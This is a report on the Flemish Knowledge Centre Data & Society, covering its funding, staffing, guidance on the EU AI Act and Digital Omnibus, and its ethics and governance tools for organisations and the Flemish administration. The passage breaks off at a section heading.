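# Flanders' Knowledge Centre Data &amp; Society and KU Leuven's role in it

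## How the centre was set up, who runs it and who pays

The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij (Knowledge Centre Data & Society) is a Belgian centre, founded in 2019, that advises organisations and policymakers on the legal, ethical and social aspects of artificial intelligence (AI). Three university research groups run it: imec-SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), imec-MICT at Ghent University (UGent) and the Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP) at KU Leuven. The first two are social science groups with ties to imec, a large Flemish research institute for nano- and digital technology, and CiTiP is the legal partner. The Flemish government funds the centre with about 750,000 euros a year.

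Belgium is a federal state, and Flanders, its Dutch-speaking north, has its own parliament and government. The Flemish government makes policy on the economy, innovation, research and education and has its own budget for them, although the federal government keeps some relevant powers, such as tax relief for research. Flanders could therefore draw up an AI plan for its companies and universities without waiting for the rest of the country, and the centre depends on Flemish ministers for its money.

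Much of the law that the centre explains comes from the European Union. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in every member state and sets duties according to a system's risk. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, must meet strict requirements on, for example, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and AI-generated images are subject to lighter transparency duties, makers of general-purpose models have their own rules, and most other AI systems face few obligations. The Act also distinguishes between the provider, which puts a system on the market, such as a firm selling a recruitment tool, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a hospital screening nurses with that tool. The duties take effect in stages, and a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened some and postponed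 others. Flanders planned the centre before any of these rules existed. The European Commission had presented a coordinated AI plan in December 2018, with much about ethics and "human-centric" AI, but it did not propose the AI Act until 2021.

### The Flemish AI plan of March 2019

The Vlaamse Regering's *Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2019) proposes the centre in one paragraph. Philippe Muyters, then minister for work, economy and innovation, presented the 25-page note to the Flemish government on 22 March 2019, after about a year of preparation. The consultancy PwC compared Flanders with other regions and countries in spring 2018, and 130 people from government, universities and business met on 3 July to discuss the results. The main worry was competitiveness. The note cites a McKinsey ranking of 41 countries that placed Belgium among those with a strong starting position,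 though the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and Finland did better in many categories.

The Flemish AI plan has three parts. The first pays for strategic basic research on four problems: complex decisions based on data, energy-efficient AI on small devices, systems in which many independent actors interact, and AI that works with people in a human-like way. VLAIO, the Flemish agency for innovation and enterprise, leads the second part, which is about the use of AI by businesses. The third is supporting policy (*flankerend beleid*), which covers awareness, training and ethics.

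As part of its supporting policy, the Flemish Government proposed a "Kenniscentrum Ethiek", a knowledge centre for ethics. The centre would follow international trends in the ethical handling of AI, in sectors from biotechnology and machine building to food, and give expert advice when the use of AI raised policy questions or problems in Flanders. It was meant to benefit government, business, civil society, education, research and citizens.

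In the same note, the government said that concerns about new technology are often justified, but that debates about them tend to get stuck on unwanted effects and overlook the opportunities, for example in health care. It proposed "ethics by design", which means raising ethical questions while a system is still being designed, and cited as a warning a recruitment tool at Amazon that produced discriminatory results. On this reasoning, an ethics centre helps bring AI into use by catching faults early. Neither of the two tasks explicitly includes asking whether a given use of AI should go ahead at all, although expert advice could lead to that question.

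Flanders had reserved 60 million euros for three action plans, on AI, cybersecurity and personalised medicine, and 30 million of that was for AI. The text of the note, however, allocates 32 million to AI: 12.185 million for research, 15 million for business and 4.815 million for supporting policy. The table that moves the money between budget lines adds up to 30 million. The difference is in the business part, where the text lists 2 million for a call for projects at university colleges (*hogescholen*) and the table has no matching amount. The OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025), an entry in its international database of AI policies, also gives the larger total, as 32 million a year.

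The discrepancy makes little difference to the ethics centre's share. Its 750,000 euros were 2.5% of 30 million, or 2.3% of 32 million. The centre's share of the money for supporting policy was just under 16%, and most of the rest of that money went to digital skills.

| Supporting policy in the 2019 plan | Euros a year |
|---|---|
| Digital skills of students in higher education and doctoral researchers | 1,000,000 |
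| Digital skills in secondary education | 1,000,000 |
| Digital skills of people already in the labour market | 1,000,000 |
| Knowledge institution for ethics | 750,000 |
| Science communication by existing organisations | 500,000 |
| Outreach, such as a website, prizes and coordination | 415,000 |
| Online AI course for the general public | 150,000 |
| Total | 4,815,000 |

The note sets out the ethics centre's tasks and budget but no measure of its success, and leaves the details to later decisions. The Flemish Government wanted to judge the research part by publications, start-ups, industrial partnerships and outside funding, and the business part by the number of companies it reached. Even the online course, whose budget was a fifth of the ethics centre's, had a target, modelled on a Finnish example, of giving 100,000 people in Flanders a basic knowledge of AI within three years.

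### From ethics to data and society

The note also did not specify who would run the ethics centre, although it made imec the coordinator of the research part and VLAIO the leader of the business part. It did narrow the options by ruling out new legal structures and requiring the plan to work through existing organisations. The partnership of research groups that came about fits that rule. VUB describes the centre as made up of three existing research centres, with funding from the Flemish Department of Economy, Science and Innovation (EWI).

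The centre had a new name, Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, by the time it opened. Computable, a Belgian IT trade publication, reported that Hilde Crevits, who had succeeded Muyters as minister for innovation, opened it on the VUB campus. Crevits said that technological progress also calls for deep ethical reflection, that such reflection widens public support for digitalisation and AI, and that ethical frameworks could set Flanders, Belgium and Europe apart from the world's great powers. Her emphasis on public support echoes the plan, in which supporting policy was meant to let people see new technology as something they help to shape.

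Neither the plan nor Computable's report gives a reason for the new name, but the remit was now much wider than that of the proposed Kenniscentrum Ethiek. It added law and society to ethics, and covered other data-driven applications as well as AI. It was still no wider than supporting policy as a whole, which the Vlaamse Regering had defined from the start as covering the legal, ethical, democratic and socio-economic aspects of AI. In effect, the centre took over the full breadth of the plan's third part, except for most of the training.

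The centre's work also changed. The 2019 proposal describes a small observatory with an advice desk. According to Computable, the new centre would also turn its member groups' research into accessible reports, guidelines and toolkits. VUB says the centre supports umbrella organisations with up-to-date knowledge, guidelines and courses for trainers, which they pass on through their own channels. This is a sensible economy for a centre of this size, since 750,000 euros will not pay for individual advice to every Flemish company with a question about AI. It also makes the centre's influence harder to trace, because much of it runs through other organisations.

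Official descriptions of the centre still differ, as the two entries in the OECD's database show. The entry on the AI plan describes the centre as helping practitioners take ethical issues into account when they design, build and introduce AI applications. The other, the OECD's *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society* (2025), gives its aim as achieving the greatest social and/or economic benefits of AI, and classifies it under public awareness and communication campaigns. That category is an odd fit for a body that writes legal guidance, though it matches the role the original plan gave to awareness.

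### The grant since 2020

The centre's funding has been stable. According to the Departement WEWIS's *Speurgids 2025* (2026), the government's annual guide to its spending on the economy, science and innovation, the centre was first funded in 2020, from the money for the Flemish AI plan, and has had its own budget line since 2021. The Departement EWI's list of core tasks for 2023 gives a sum of 0.750 million euros, the same as in the plan four years earlier. The *Speurgids* lists 0.75 million for 2024 and 756,000 for 2025.

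A separate budget line gives the centre some protection, because it no longer has to compete each year with the other items in the AI plan, but its grant rose by only 0.8% between 2023 and 2025. Grants to three institutions of similar size on the same government list, the Vlerick Business School, the Orpheus Institute for research in music and the Antwerp Management School, rose by between 2.3% and 2.7%. Belgian prices rose faster than any of these grants. Funding for the research part of the AI plan increased more. The Departement WEWIS puts it at 13.98 million euros in 2025, compared with 12.185 million in the 2019 plan, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same spending.

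Flemish budget documents classify the centre in different ways. The *Speurgids* discusses it under policy-relevant research but records the whole grant as scientific and technological services, a category for work that helps to spread and apply knowledge, and none of it as research and development. The Departement WEWIS plan for 2025 lists the centre among thirteen specialised knowledge institutions, which range from a botanical garden to an institute for tropical medicine. Of these, only the Antwerp Management School receives less. The centre accounts for less than 0.06% of the department's budget for economy, science and innovation, which exceeds 1.3 billion euros.

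On 1 January 2025, EWI merged with the department for work and social economy to form the Department of Work, Economy, Science, Innovation and Social Economy (WEWIS). The OECD's entry on the centre, dated July 2025, still refers to EWI. WEWIS has three ministers. Matthias Diependaele, who also heads the Flemish government as minister-president, is responsible for economy, science and innovation, and therefore for the centre's grant.

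In *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap, Innovatie en Industrie*, the explanation that accompanies the budget, Diependaele announced for 2026 that the government would renew its covenant with the centre to build up legal and ethical expertise on AI. The government seems to support the centre even while cutting spending elsewhere. The same document sets out savings of more than 77 million euros, and its summary lists several small beneficiaries that will lose money, including science communication and the Flemish academy of sciences, but not the centre. The announcement doesn't mention the social side of the centre's work, although one sentence in a budget summary is weak evidence that the work will change. Larger sums for AI go to other projects. The 2025 budget included 11.6 million euros in new money, about fifteen times the centre's grant, for the AI Factory Antenna,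 which is to give Flemish researchers and companies access to European AI computing facilities.

### Management and audiences

Pieter Duysburgh, the centre's operational lead according to SMIT's staff profile, manages it day to day from Brussels. Duysburgh trained in sociology and journalism and previously worked on digital inclusion and participatory design. Duysburgh also helps organisations make ethics part of how they govern their AI projects, studies how employees can have a say when AI arrives at work, and contributes to amai!, the Flemish programme that informs the public about AI and involves people in its development. The three groups divide the work roughly by discipline, with law at CiTiP and social research at the other two, but the public descriptions by VUB and the OECD do not list each group's tasks or its share of the grant.

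The centre comes under the steering committee of the AI plan. The Vlaamse Regering gave the committee at most twelve members, from business and research, with VLAIO and the department as joint leaders. It asked the committee to evaluate the programme's operation and impact, looking in particular at industrial relevance and at scientific standing by international comparison, and to adjust the programme where necessary. Those criteria suit the plan's two large parts but are little help in judging the quality of ethical or legal advice. The note does not reserve a seat for civil society, although it lists civil society among the ethics centre's beneficiaries.

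The centre's stated audiences have shifted over the years. When it opened, Computable listed them as business, policymakers, civil society and the general public. VUB and the OECD both name companies, policymakers, regulators and citizens. The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Vacature jobstudent*, a 2026 advertisement for a student job, lists only business and policymakers as "our target groups" (in translation), omitting regulators and citizens.

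This is limited evidence, because the same advertisement also promises tools, reports and events for companies, policymakers, civil society and citizens. The job consists largely of work with the public at science festivals, citizen panels and workshops, much of it for amai!. One plausible reading is that the centre now aims its own advice at professionals and reaches citizens mainly through amai!.

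## Guidance on the AI Act and KU Leuven's part in it

Researchers from CiTiP, the centre's legal partner, explain AI law to people outside the university, including different groups in the AI sector, and help write legal guidelines. According to profiles on a VUB events page, Wannes Ooms does both and researches liability and the rules on AI and data. Lotte Cools works on AI, data governance and data protection, and previously worked in the Litigation Chamber of the Belgian data protection authority, which rules on complaints about the use of personal data.

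A third CiTiP researcher, Thomas Gils, has been responsible for the centre's policy monitor, a running record of AI policy and legislation, and for policy prototyping, in which people try out a rule before they have to apply it (International Institute of Communications, *Thomas Gils*, undated profile). VUB's page is also undated, and one profile on it still refers to the "upcoming" AI Act, so the division of tasks may have changed.

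KU Leuven's contribution to the centre's recent publications is harder to identify. Sabra Ibnouthen and Sultan Erdogan signed the centre's 2026 guide to the AI Act's transparency duties, but its web page lists no university for either. CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, lists Erdogan under the centre itself. The web page for the centre's AI Act timeline names no authors.

Other work on the Act clearly comes from Brussels. Pieter Duysburgh of VUB signed the report on an AI Act session for companies. Nathan Pelgrims, also at VUB, wrote a September 2026 issue of *brAInfood*, the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's series of short introductions to AI. SMIT's staff profile *Nathan Pelgrims* describes the job as helping organisations with ethical, social and legal decisions about AI. The ethicist Dennis Vanden Auweele joined in April 2026 and works on legal as well as ethical issues,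 according to SMIT's *Dennis Vanden Auweele*. Both previously worked at KU Leuven, but that doesn't make their current work a KU Leuven contribution. CiTiP therefore does not do all the legal work, and the 2026 guidance is best credited to the centre as a whole.

### The AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the AI Act is about AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems with an understanding of their risks. It applies to providers and deployers regardless of their system's risk level, so it affects far more Flemish organisations than the rules on high-risk systems do. In 2025, 58.8% of Flemish companies used AI, according to AI Barometer figures that Pelgrims cites. Many of them reported that they lacked knowledge about AI and were unsure how to use it safely and within the rules.

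The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, an information sheet of 29 August 2026, explains to organisations what the AI Act's AI literacy duty is, how to meet it, who supervises it and what the sanctions are.

The Digital Omnibus on AI changed Article 4 of the AI Act in the summer of 2026. From 2 February 2025, the article had obliged providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of that literacy. They must still consider these people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, as well as the context in which the systems will be used and the people on whom they will be used.

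The centre calls the new version an *inspanningsverbintenis*, a duty of effort, which Belgian law distinguishes from a duty of result. A doctor, for example, must normally treat a patient with proper care but does not promise a cure. Similarly, an employer must make a real attempt to improve its staff's understanding of AI, but does not break the law merely because some of them still know little.

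The change is smaller than that label might suggest, because the old article already contained the words "as far as possible" and so was never a strict guarantee. The Omnibus removed the target, so an authority can now ask only whether the measures were a serious attempt to support learning. Before, it could have asked whether staff had reached a sufficient level and, if not, whether the employer could reasonably have done more. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform AI Campus, interprets the change the same way and welcomes the decision to keep the article rather than delete it.

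Article 4 sets no required level of AI knowledge to test staff against, so the centre tells organisations that the article does not oblige them to measure or evaluate their employees' knowledge systematically. Employers still need some idea of what their employees know, because their measures must take account of employees' knowledge and experience. A conversation or a short questionnaire could be enough. For organisations that want to go further, the centre has published a separate report on measuring AI literacy as a voluntary aid.

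The centre admits that there is no clear-cut answer on how to meet the duty. Its sheet covers minimum requirements and best practices, but the article does not prescribe a course, a certificate or a number of hours. The article's reference to context rules out some easy solutions. For example, a general webinar about chatbots would do little for a nurse whose software flags urgent scans, because it would not cover the errors that matter in that job.

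National authorities are responsible for supervision and sanctions, and the centre cannot inspect or fine organisations. The 2024 Act sets maximum fines for breaches such as violating the bans or the rules on high-risk systems, but none specifically for Article 4, so any penalty for breaching it depends on national law. According to the centre, the emphasis is now on support from the European Commission and the member states rather than on punishment. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, will draw up recommendations on this support. The Commission expects the change to reduce paperwork for organisations, but authorities would also find the duty hard to enforce against any employer that has taken some step to meet it.

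### New dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU digital law. The final text took effect in late July 2026. On 26 August, the centre published a timeline of the new deadlines in its *brAInfood* series.

The largest change is the delay to the rules on high-risk systems. A 2025 document of the Council of the EU still gave their starting dates as 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The Omnibus postponed the first date by sixteen months and the second by a year.

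| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty (softened in 2026) and the first bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, with a transition period for certain existing systems |
| 2 December 2026 | New ban on AI for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate content; end of the transition period for transparency |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III |
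| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The new ban prohibits users from generating or manipulating such material with an AI system. Providers may not offer systems intended for that purpose. They also may not offer a general image generator if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and they have not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it.

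The Omnibus also changes the rules on testing for bias. To find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, for example, a company may need data on ethnic origin, which European privacy law protects especially strictly. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers of any AI system, not only high-risk ones, to process such data to detect and reduce bias. They must apply safeguards and may use the data only when strictly necessary, meaning that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

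Manufacturers benefit from several other changes. AI in machinery now has to meet only the machinery sector's safety rules. For other products under Annex I, some of the Act's requirements may be limited where sector law already gives equal or better protection. Where a product falls under both annexes, the provider follows the sector law's assessment procedure. The Omnibus also extends some concessions for small and medium-sized businesses to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category.

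The transparency duties in Article 50, by contrast, began on 2 August 2026 as planned, although certain systems already on the market had until 2 December. The law firm Pinsent Masons also reported this delay. The Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Tool* (2026) helps organisations find out which duties apply to them. Users first check whether their system falls under the AI Act, then which transparency duties they have as provider or deployer, and finally whether the information they give meets the general conditions. For each duty, they check whether it applies, whether there is an exception and what they have to do.

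The centre recommends assessing each duty separately, because one system can trigger several duties and one organisation can be both provider and deployer. A newspaper that builds its own chatbot and uses it to write articles would be both. Pinsent Masons similarly advised companies to map where they produce or use AI-generated content and not to treat transparency as a purely technical matter of labelling.

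### What an employer with a CV-screening tool has to do

If a Flemish company buys software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, the software firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. Recruitment tools are high-risk systems, as the Dutch data protection authority also points out, so the rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

The company already has duties before then. The timeline's web page could mislead a reader, because one sentence gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which "the AI Act" applies to Annex III systems, when only the high-risk rules start on that date. Article 4 already obliges the company to support the AI literacy of the recruiters who use the tool, though it doesn't have to set them an exam. A session on what the ranking is based on, which applicants it may underrate and when to overrule it would fit the article well, since the article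 refers to the people on whom an organisation uses AI.

Some tools raise further questions now. If the software also analyses video interviews, the company must make sure it does not infer emotions, which the Act has banned in the workplace since February 2025, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. If it includes a chatbot that answers applicants, the provider must make sure they know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. This duty does not apply to a program that only sorts CVs in the background. Privacy and anti-discrimination law apply whatever the AI Act's timetable.

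Article 26(2) requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In its literacy sheet, the centre warns that this duty "continues to apply in full" (in translation) despite the softer Article 4. This is true of the duty's content, which the Omnibus did not change. But the duty is one of the high-risk rules, so for a CV-screening tool it starts only on 2 December 2027. An employer who reads the sheet without the timeline could easily conclude that the duty is already binding.

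When it does start, it will require more than Article 4 does. A recruiter who oversees the tool must be competent, so supporting that recruiter's learning will no longer be enough. The company will probably need to check this competence, even though Article 4 requires no measurement. It must also give the overseer enough authority to reject a ranking, which a course can't provide because it depends on how the company organises recruitment.

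Other duties in Article 26 will start on the same day. The company will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool works, keep its logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Under the 2024 Act, the maximum fine for breaking these duties is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two.

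Under the transitional rules of the 2024 Act, high-risk systems already on the market before the starting date fall under these duties only once their design changes significantly. Public authorities have separate deadlines. A private employer that buys its tool in 2026 might be exempt for a while, but recruitment software changes often, and the employer may not know which update counts as significant. It would be safer to prepare for December 2027 and to require the provider in the purchase contract to report such changes and supply instructions and logs.

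The centre has given companies similar practical help in person. On 20 October 2026 it held a session called "AI Act made simple" at the Flanders AI Forum in Mechelen. According to the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij's *Terugblik Flanders AI Forum 2026*, participants learned whether the Act covers them, in which role, and which deadlines had moved. The session also covered agreements with suppliers, and participants took home a checklist of first steps. For an employer with a CV-screening tool, that combination is more useful than a list of dates, because the employer's obligations depend first on whether it is a provider or a deployer.

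### The policy monitor and tests of new rules

The Omnibus also shows why an organisation might want someone to follow the law on its behalf. The AP urged makers of recruitment systems to prepare for requirements in 2026, which was sound advice at the time, but the Omnibus later postponed those requirements. According to CPDP, the centre monitors Flemish, Belgian and European policy and legislation. All three levels matter to a Flemish organisation, since Belgium has to organise the supervision of the AI Act and Flanders has its own AI policy.

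For most companies, a running record of policy documents is probably less useful than guidance that draws on it. In 2026, the main menu of the centre's website has headings for themes, publications, tools, events and news, but none for the policy monitor. Visitors are more likely to find the timeline or the literacy sheet. Both appeared about a month after the Omnibus took effect. That is reasonably fast for a small centre in the summer holidays, though AI Campus had explained the new Article 4 by 28 July.

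Policy prototyping tests how a rule works in practice. In 2026 the Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij looked for participants in such an exercise on Article 25(4) of the AI Act. The article requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of the tools, services and components that it builds into the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

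The maker of a CV-screening tool, for example, might buy a component that recognises diplomas and job titles. To document its system properly, the maker needs to know how well that component handles foreign diplomas, and that information may be available only from the supplier. The supplier may want to protect trade secrets or avoid liability for a use it did not foresee. The Act requires the two to reach an agreement but leaves much of the agreement's content open.

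In its exercise, the centre studies the minimum requirements for such contracts. It invited AI providers, their suppliers and lawyers experienced in drafting IT contracts, so that both sides of the negotiation would have a say. It did not seek out employers that use the finished systems, which makes sense for this provision because they are not parties to these contracts.

The centre had made the call before, which may mean that it had trouble finding enough participants the first time. The postponement at least gives the exercise more time to be useful, since makers of recruitment tools now need these agreements by December 2027 instead of August 2026.

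## Helping organisations put AI ethics into practice

Because the AI Act imposes few duties on most AI systems, organisations that want to use AI responsibly have to do much of the work voluntarily. The centre supports them with free tools, training and advice on AI governance, the roles, rules and checks through which an organisation decides how to use AI. The ethics centre IZEW at the University of Tübingen lists the Flemish tools among useful collections, mentioning games, workshop formats, checklists and assessment tools on subjects from data protection to transparency.

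### A set of cards and a hospital project

GenAI Blind Spots is the centre's set of cards for teams that use generative AI, for example to write texts or run analyses. According to VUB, the speed of these systems can hide risks, and the centre developed the cards to make teams pause and reflect.

The set's older American namesake, AI Blindspot, covers AI projects in general. MIT Media Lab's *A discovery process for spotting unconscious biases and structural inequalities in AI* presents nine possible blind spots across the planning, building and deploying stages. Its questions differ from the centre's, but both sets assume that a team can find problems by discussing what it may have overlooked.

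Suppose a Flemish hospital wants software that predicts which patients will miss their outpatient appointments. In the planning stage, the team first considers why it wants this particular technology. The hospital wants fewer empty slots, and texting every patient might achieve much of that without prediction. The team also has to say what will happen to patients the software flags as likely no-shows. The hospital could phone them with a reminder or book a second patient into the same slot.

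The team next examines the data. The hospital's records cover people who were given appointments in the past, so they contain little about newcomers to the city or people who gave up after a long wait. Under "abusability", the team considers what vulnerabilities the system might expose. A doctor could, for instance, use the score to put off patients who seem unreliable. Privacy is also a problem, because a list of missed psychiatric appointments is sensitive even if the hospital only uses it for planning.

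In the building stage, the team has to choose how to measure success, and accuracy, the obvious measure, is a bad choice. If 100 out of 1,000 patients miss their appointments, a model that predicts that everyone will come is right 90% of the time but useless. A better model might flag 150 patients, 60 of whom miss their appointments. It finds more than half of the missed appointments, yet it is right only 87% of the time, because it overlooks 40 absentees and wrongly flags 90 people who come. Phoning those 90 people wastes a few minutes each, whereas if the hospital double-books them, they arrive on time and have to share their slot.

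Those 90 people are unlikely to be a random group. Patients with irregular shifts, no car or poor Dutch probably miss more appointments, so a postcode or a record of past absences can stand in for income or origin even if the hospital leaves income and origin out of the data. The cards' term for this is discrimination by proxy. The more sensitive the system's use, the more explanation it needs. A receptionist can make a reminder call without knowing the reason for a score, but a patient who repeatedly has to wait because of their score has a better claim to an explanation.

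After the launch, the team has to watch for changes that affect the system's performance. For example, a new bus line or a switch to video consultations could change which patients miss their appointments. Patients also need a way to challenge the system, but this is of little use unless the hospital tells them that the system scores them.

After an hour or two with these questions, the hospital could well decide to phone patients rather than double-book them, before it has signed a contract or built anything. The best argument for tools of this kind is that they are cheap, need no lawyer and help organisations find problems while plans are still easy to change.

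The team still has to make the difficult decisions itself, including how much longer one group of patients may wait than another, who will check this after six months and who can stop the project. It also needs separate legal advice, because a good discussion about privacy does not establish that the hospital may use the data. The team can argue against double-booking better than before, but it cannot stop the head of planning from choosing it.

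### Training for the people responsible

What a team finds with such cards also depends on who takes part. Without a receptionist or a patient, the hospital team might never think of the bus line. In one of its three sessions at the Flanders AI Forum in October 2026, the centre taught companies how to involve employees and end users in their plans for AI. The centre reasons that AI affects how people experience their work as well as how customers and society receive a product. It showed participants the GenAI Blind Spots cards and a second free tool, "Wat is jouw idee voor AI?" ("What is your idea for AI?"), which helps employees come up with uses for AI themselves.

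Involving employees is partly a matter of fairness, but the centre also presented it as a condition for success. That is probably a good way to interest companies, but it is less convincing when fairness and success conflict, for example when employees' main view of a new system is that they don't want it.

The centre and the training organisation VAIA gave a session on AI literacy, which covered the types of AI user in any company and the employees who are key to spreading the use of AI. Its main lesson was that a uniform approach rarely works, because jobs, responsibilities and applications require different knowledge. Participants received a framework for moving from individual initiatives to a plan for the whole organisation. The remaining session was "AI Act made simple".

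The centre's course "Verantwoorde AI in de praktijk" ("Responsible AI in practice") takes three full days, and SMIT lists it for 12 to 26 November 2026. The centre's *Twee opleidingen over verantwoorde AI in de praktijk in het najaar* describes it as a course for professionals who share responsibility for how their own organisation, or a client's, introduces AI. Over the three days, participants follow one practical case through the whole life cycle of an AI project. In each phase, they weigh the ethical and legal questions and learn which tools, frameworks and step-by-step plans can help.

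KU Leuven offers its own course for much the same audience, "Responsible AI in Practice", through its continuing education programme, PUC – KU Leuven Continue. The centre is also involved in that course and describes the two courses as complementary. People from academic institutions teach both, though neither is academic in tone.

| | The centre's course | KU Leuven's PUC course |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Dutch | English |
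| Form | Three full days in person | Online self-study and four shorter sessions, some in person |
| Subject | Ethical and legal choices in an AI project | Responsible AI across an organisation |
| Method | Practice on one continuous case | Individual study, interaction and shared reflection |

The centre's course would suit the hospital's project leader better. A single continuous case shows how the questions about missed appointments change as the project advances, which separate lectures on privacy, bias and law would not. Someone who has to write an AI policy for the entire hospital would probably get more out of the PUC course. Either course gives the employer one trained person, whose influence depends on their position.

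The centre also brings together people who already work on these questions. Its learning community "AI and ethics in practice" co-organised a free half-day event on responsible AI in healthcare in Brussels on 2 December 2025 with a learning network around eight principles for caring technology. According to VUB, that network comes from the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian philanthropic organisation, and LiCalab, the care innovation lab of the Thomas More university college.

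De Bestuurder's announcement, *Bijeenkomst lerend netwerk 'AI en ethiek in de praktijk'*, invited people to explore how AI can support health and wellbeing while safeguarding ethical values, care practices and human dignity. Including care practices is unusual but useful, because an accurate and lawful system can still leave a nurse less time to talk to patients, which a check on data and discrimination would easily miss. De Bestuurder is a website for board members, so the invitation also reached people who can change or stop a project.

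### AI governance in the Flemish administration

In 2026, the Knowledge Centre drew up a shared vision of how the Flemish administration should govern its own use of AI, together with UNESCO's Ethics of AI team and the AI expertise centre of Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's digital agency. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* lists the AI expertise centre among several Belgian initiatives for ethical and safe AI in public services, alongside a Walloon programme and a federal charter.

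The work was part of a larger UNESCO project. OECD's *AI-Ready Flemish Public Administration* (2025) describes the aim as strengthening AI governance through changes to organisation, policy and staff skills, and helping the administration implement new digital laws quickly, particularly the AI Act. The project uses UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses how well prepared a government is to deal with AI ethically. The money comes from the Technical Support Instrument, an EU programme that pays for expert help with reforms in member states, not from the centre's Flemish grant.

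The administration did not lack principles. Digitaal Vlaanderen had already committed public bodies in Flanders to AI that is democratic, trustworthy and human-centred, by which it means the best possible combination of people and AI. Staff should know what AI can and cannot do, handle data properly and consider the effects on people and the environment. For AI to count as trustworthy, every application has to meet eight conditions:

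- social and environmental wellbeing
- transparency and explainability
- accountability and the possibility to contest decisions
- human control and oversight
- fairness, inclusion and non-discrimination
- lawfulness and compliance
- robustness and safety
- privacy and data protection

Few people would object to anything on this list, but it is too general to settle practical questions, such as whether an official may use a chatbot to answer citizens' letters.

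The partners tried to fill that gap through co-creation, in which the people who will have to apply a policy help to shape it. They spoke with experts and held three interactive workshops on aspects of AI governance in the administration. They then condensed the results into a six-point vision, which the centre published on 23 October 2026 in *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* ("Give your AI principles a backbone").

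Co-creation has a known drawback, which the centre acknowledged in an earlier project. Kenniscentrum Digisprong and Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij wrote the vision paper *Responsible AI in Flemish Education* with an advisory board from the education sector. They heard every board member, looked for the "greatest common denominator", and warned readers that the text therefore leaves out the specific positions of each organisation. Such a text has broad support, but it is likely to be vaguest where the members disagreed most, which is where a school or department most needs guidance.

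Governance, the idea in the title of the vision for the administration, is also the one it develops most fully. The centre argues that governance must go beyond proclaiming principles and take a concrete institutional form, with guidelines, procedures, responsibilities, staff awareness and monitoring. The centre asks the administration which rules employees must follow, how it will track whether they apply the principles, and how it will put things right when they do not.

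An agency that uses AI to select subsidy applications for extra checks could answer them as follows. Its guideline might forbid officials to reject an application on the basis of the score alone. A named head of service would be responsible for the system, and applicants could ask for a review by an official who has not seen the score. Every three months, the agency would also check a random sample of the applications that the system had not selected, to find out whether it was missing any that needed extra checks. If the system singled out small associations without good reason, the agency would suspend it and reopen the files. Each of these measures implements one of the eight conditions and could be verified by an auditor.

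The other five points concern how to organise such measures. The centre advises the administration to build locally on a shared foundation, so that agencies don't each have to invent their own rules but can still allow for differences between, say, roads and child care. It also wants governance to be proportionate and well timed. A program that summarises minutes hardly needs the quarterly sample that makes sense for subsidies. Governance should last as long as the system does, and responsibility should increase with the use of AI.

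The final point is to keep "humanity in the loop" (in translation), a play on "human in the loop", the usual term for a person who checks a system's output. The wording matters because a person can do that job while bringing little humanity to the decision, as when an official approves two hundred scores an hour.

The centre holds public services to a higher standard than other organisations because their decisions have a large impact, they set an example, people expect them to be reliable and inclusive, and they face strict European rules. There is no sign so far that the Flemish administration has adopted the six points as binding rules, which is not surprising only six weeks after publication. Digitaal Vlaanderen's involvement makes adoption more likely, because the agency issued the principles and helped to write the advice on how to apply them.

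In the vision, the centre also answers the main objection to its tools, that nothing obliges an organisation to act on what they reveal. In the hospital, a procedure could require the director to approve double-booking in writing after reading the team's objections. The head of planning could then no longer ignore those objections, and someone would be answerable for the decision. The centre also offers this kind of help to organisations outside government. With FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, it made ALLY, a guide that Emilie Maccarini describes as a way for organisations to develop a lasting governance strategy for trustworthy AI.

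This answer works only in part, because ALLY is as voluntary as the cards. An organisation still has to choose to bind itself, though the board now makes that decision instead of the project team. Boards that ask for such a guide probably already take AI ethics seriously. A careless company can ignore all of this until a law, a customer or a scandal forces it to act, and the AI Act will rarely do so for systems outside the high-risk category.

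The Flemish administration is different because the government can instruct its own departments to appoint someone responsible, keep records and review their systems. Officials could still fill in the forms and carry on as before. It would be a better sign if a department changed or abandoned an AI project because of one of these checks.

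## The centre in public debate and what is known of its effect

The centre's guidance and tools mostly reach organisations that want help. It has to take part in public debate to influence the rules or the views of people outside those organisations.

### The 2020 consultation on the Commission's white paper

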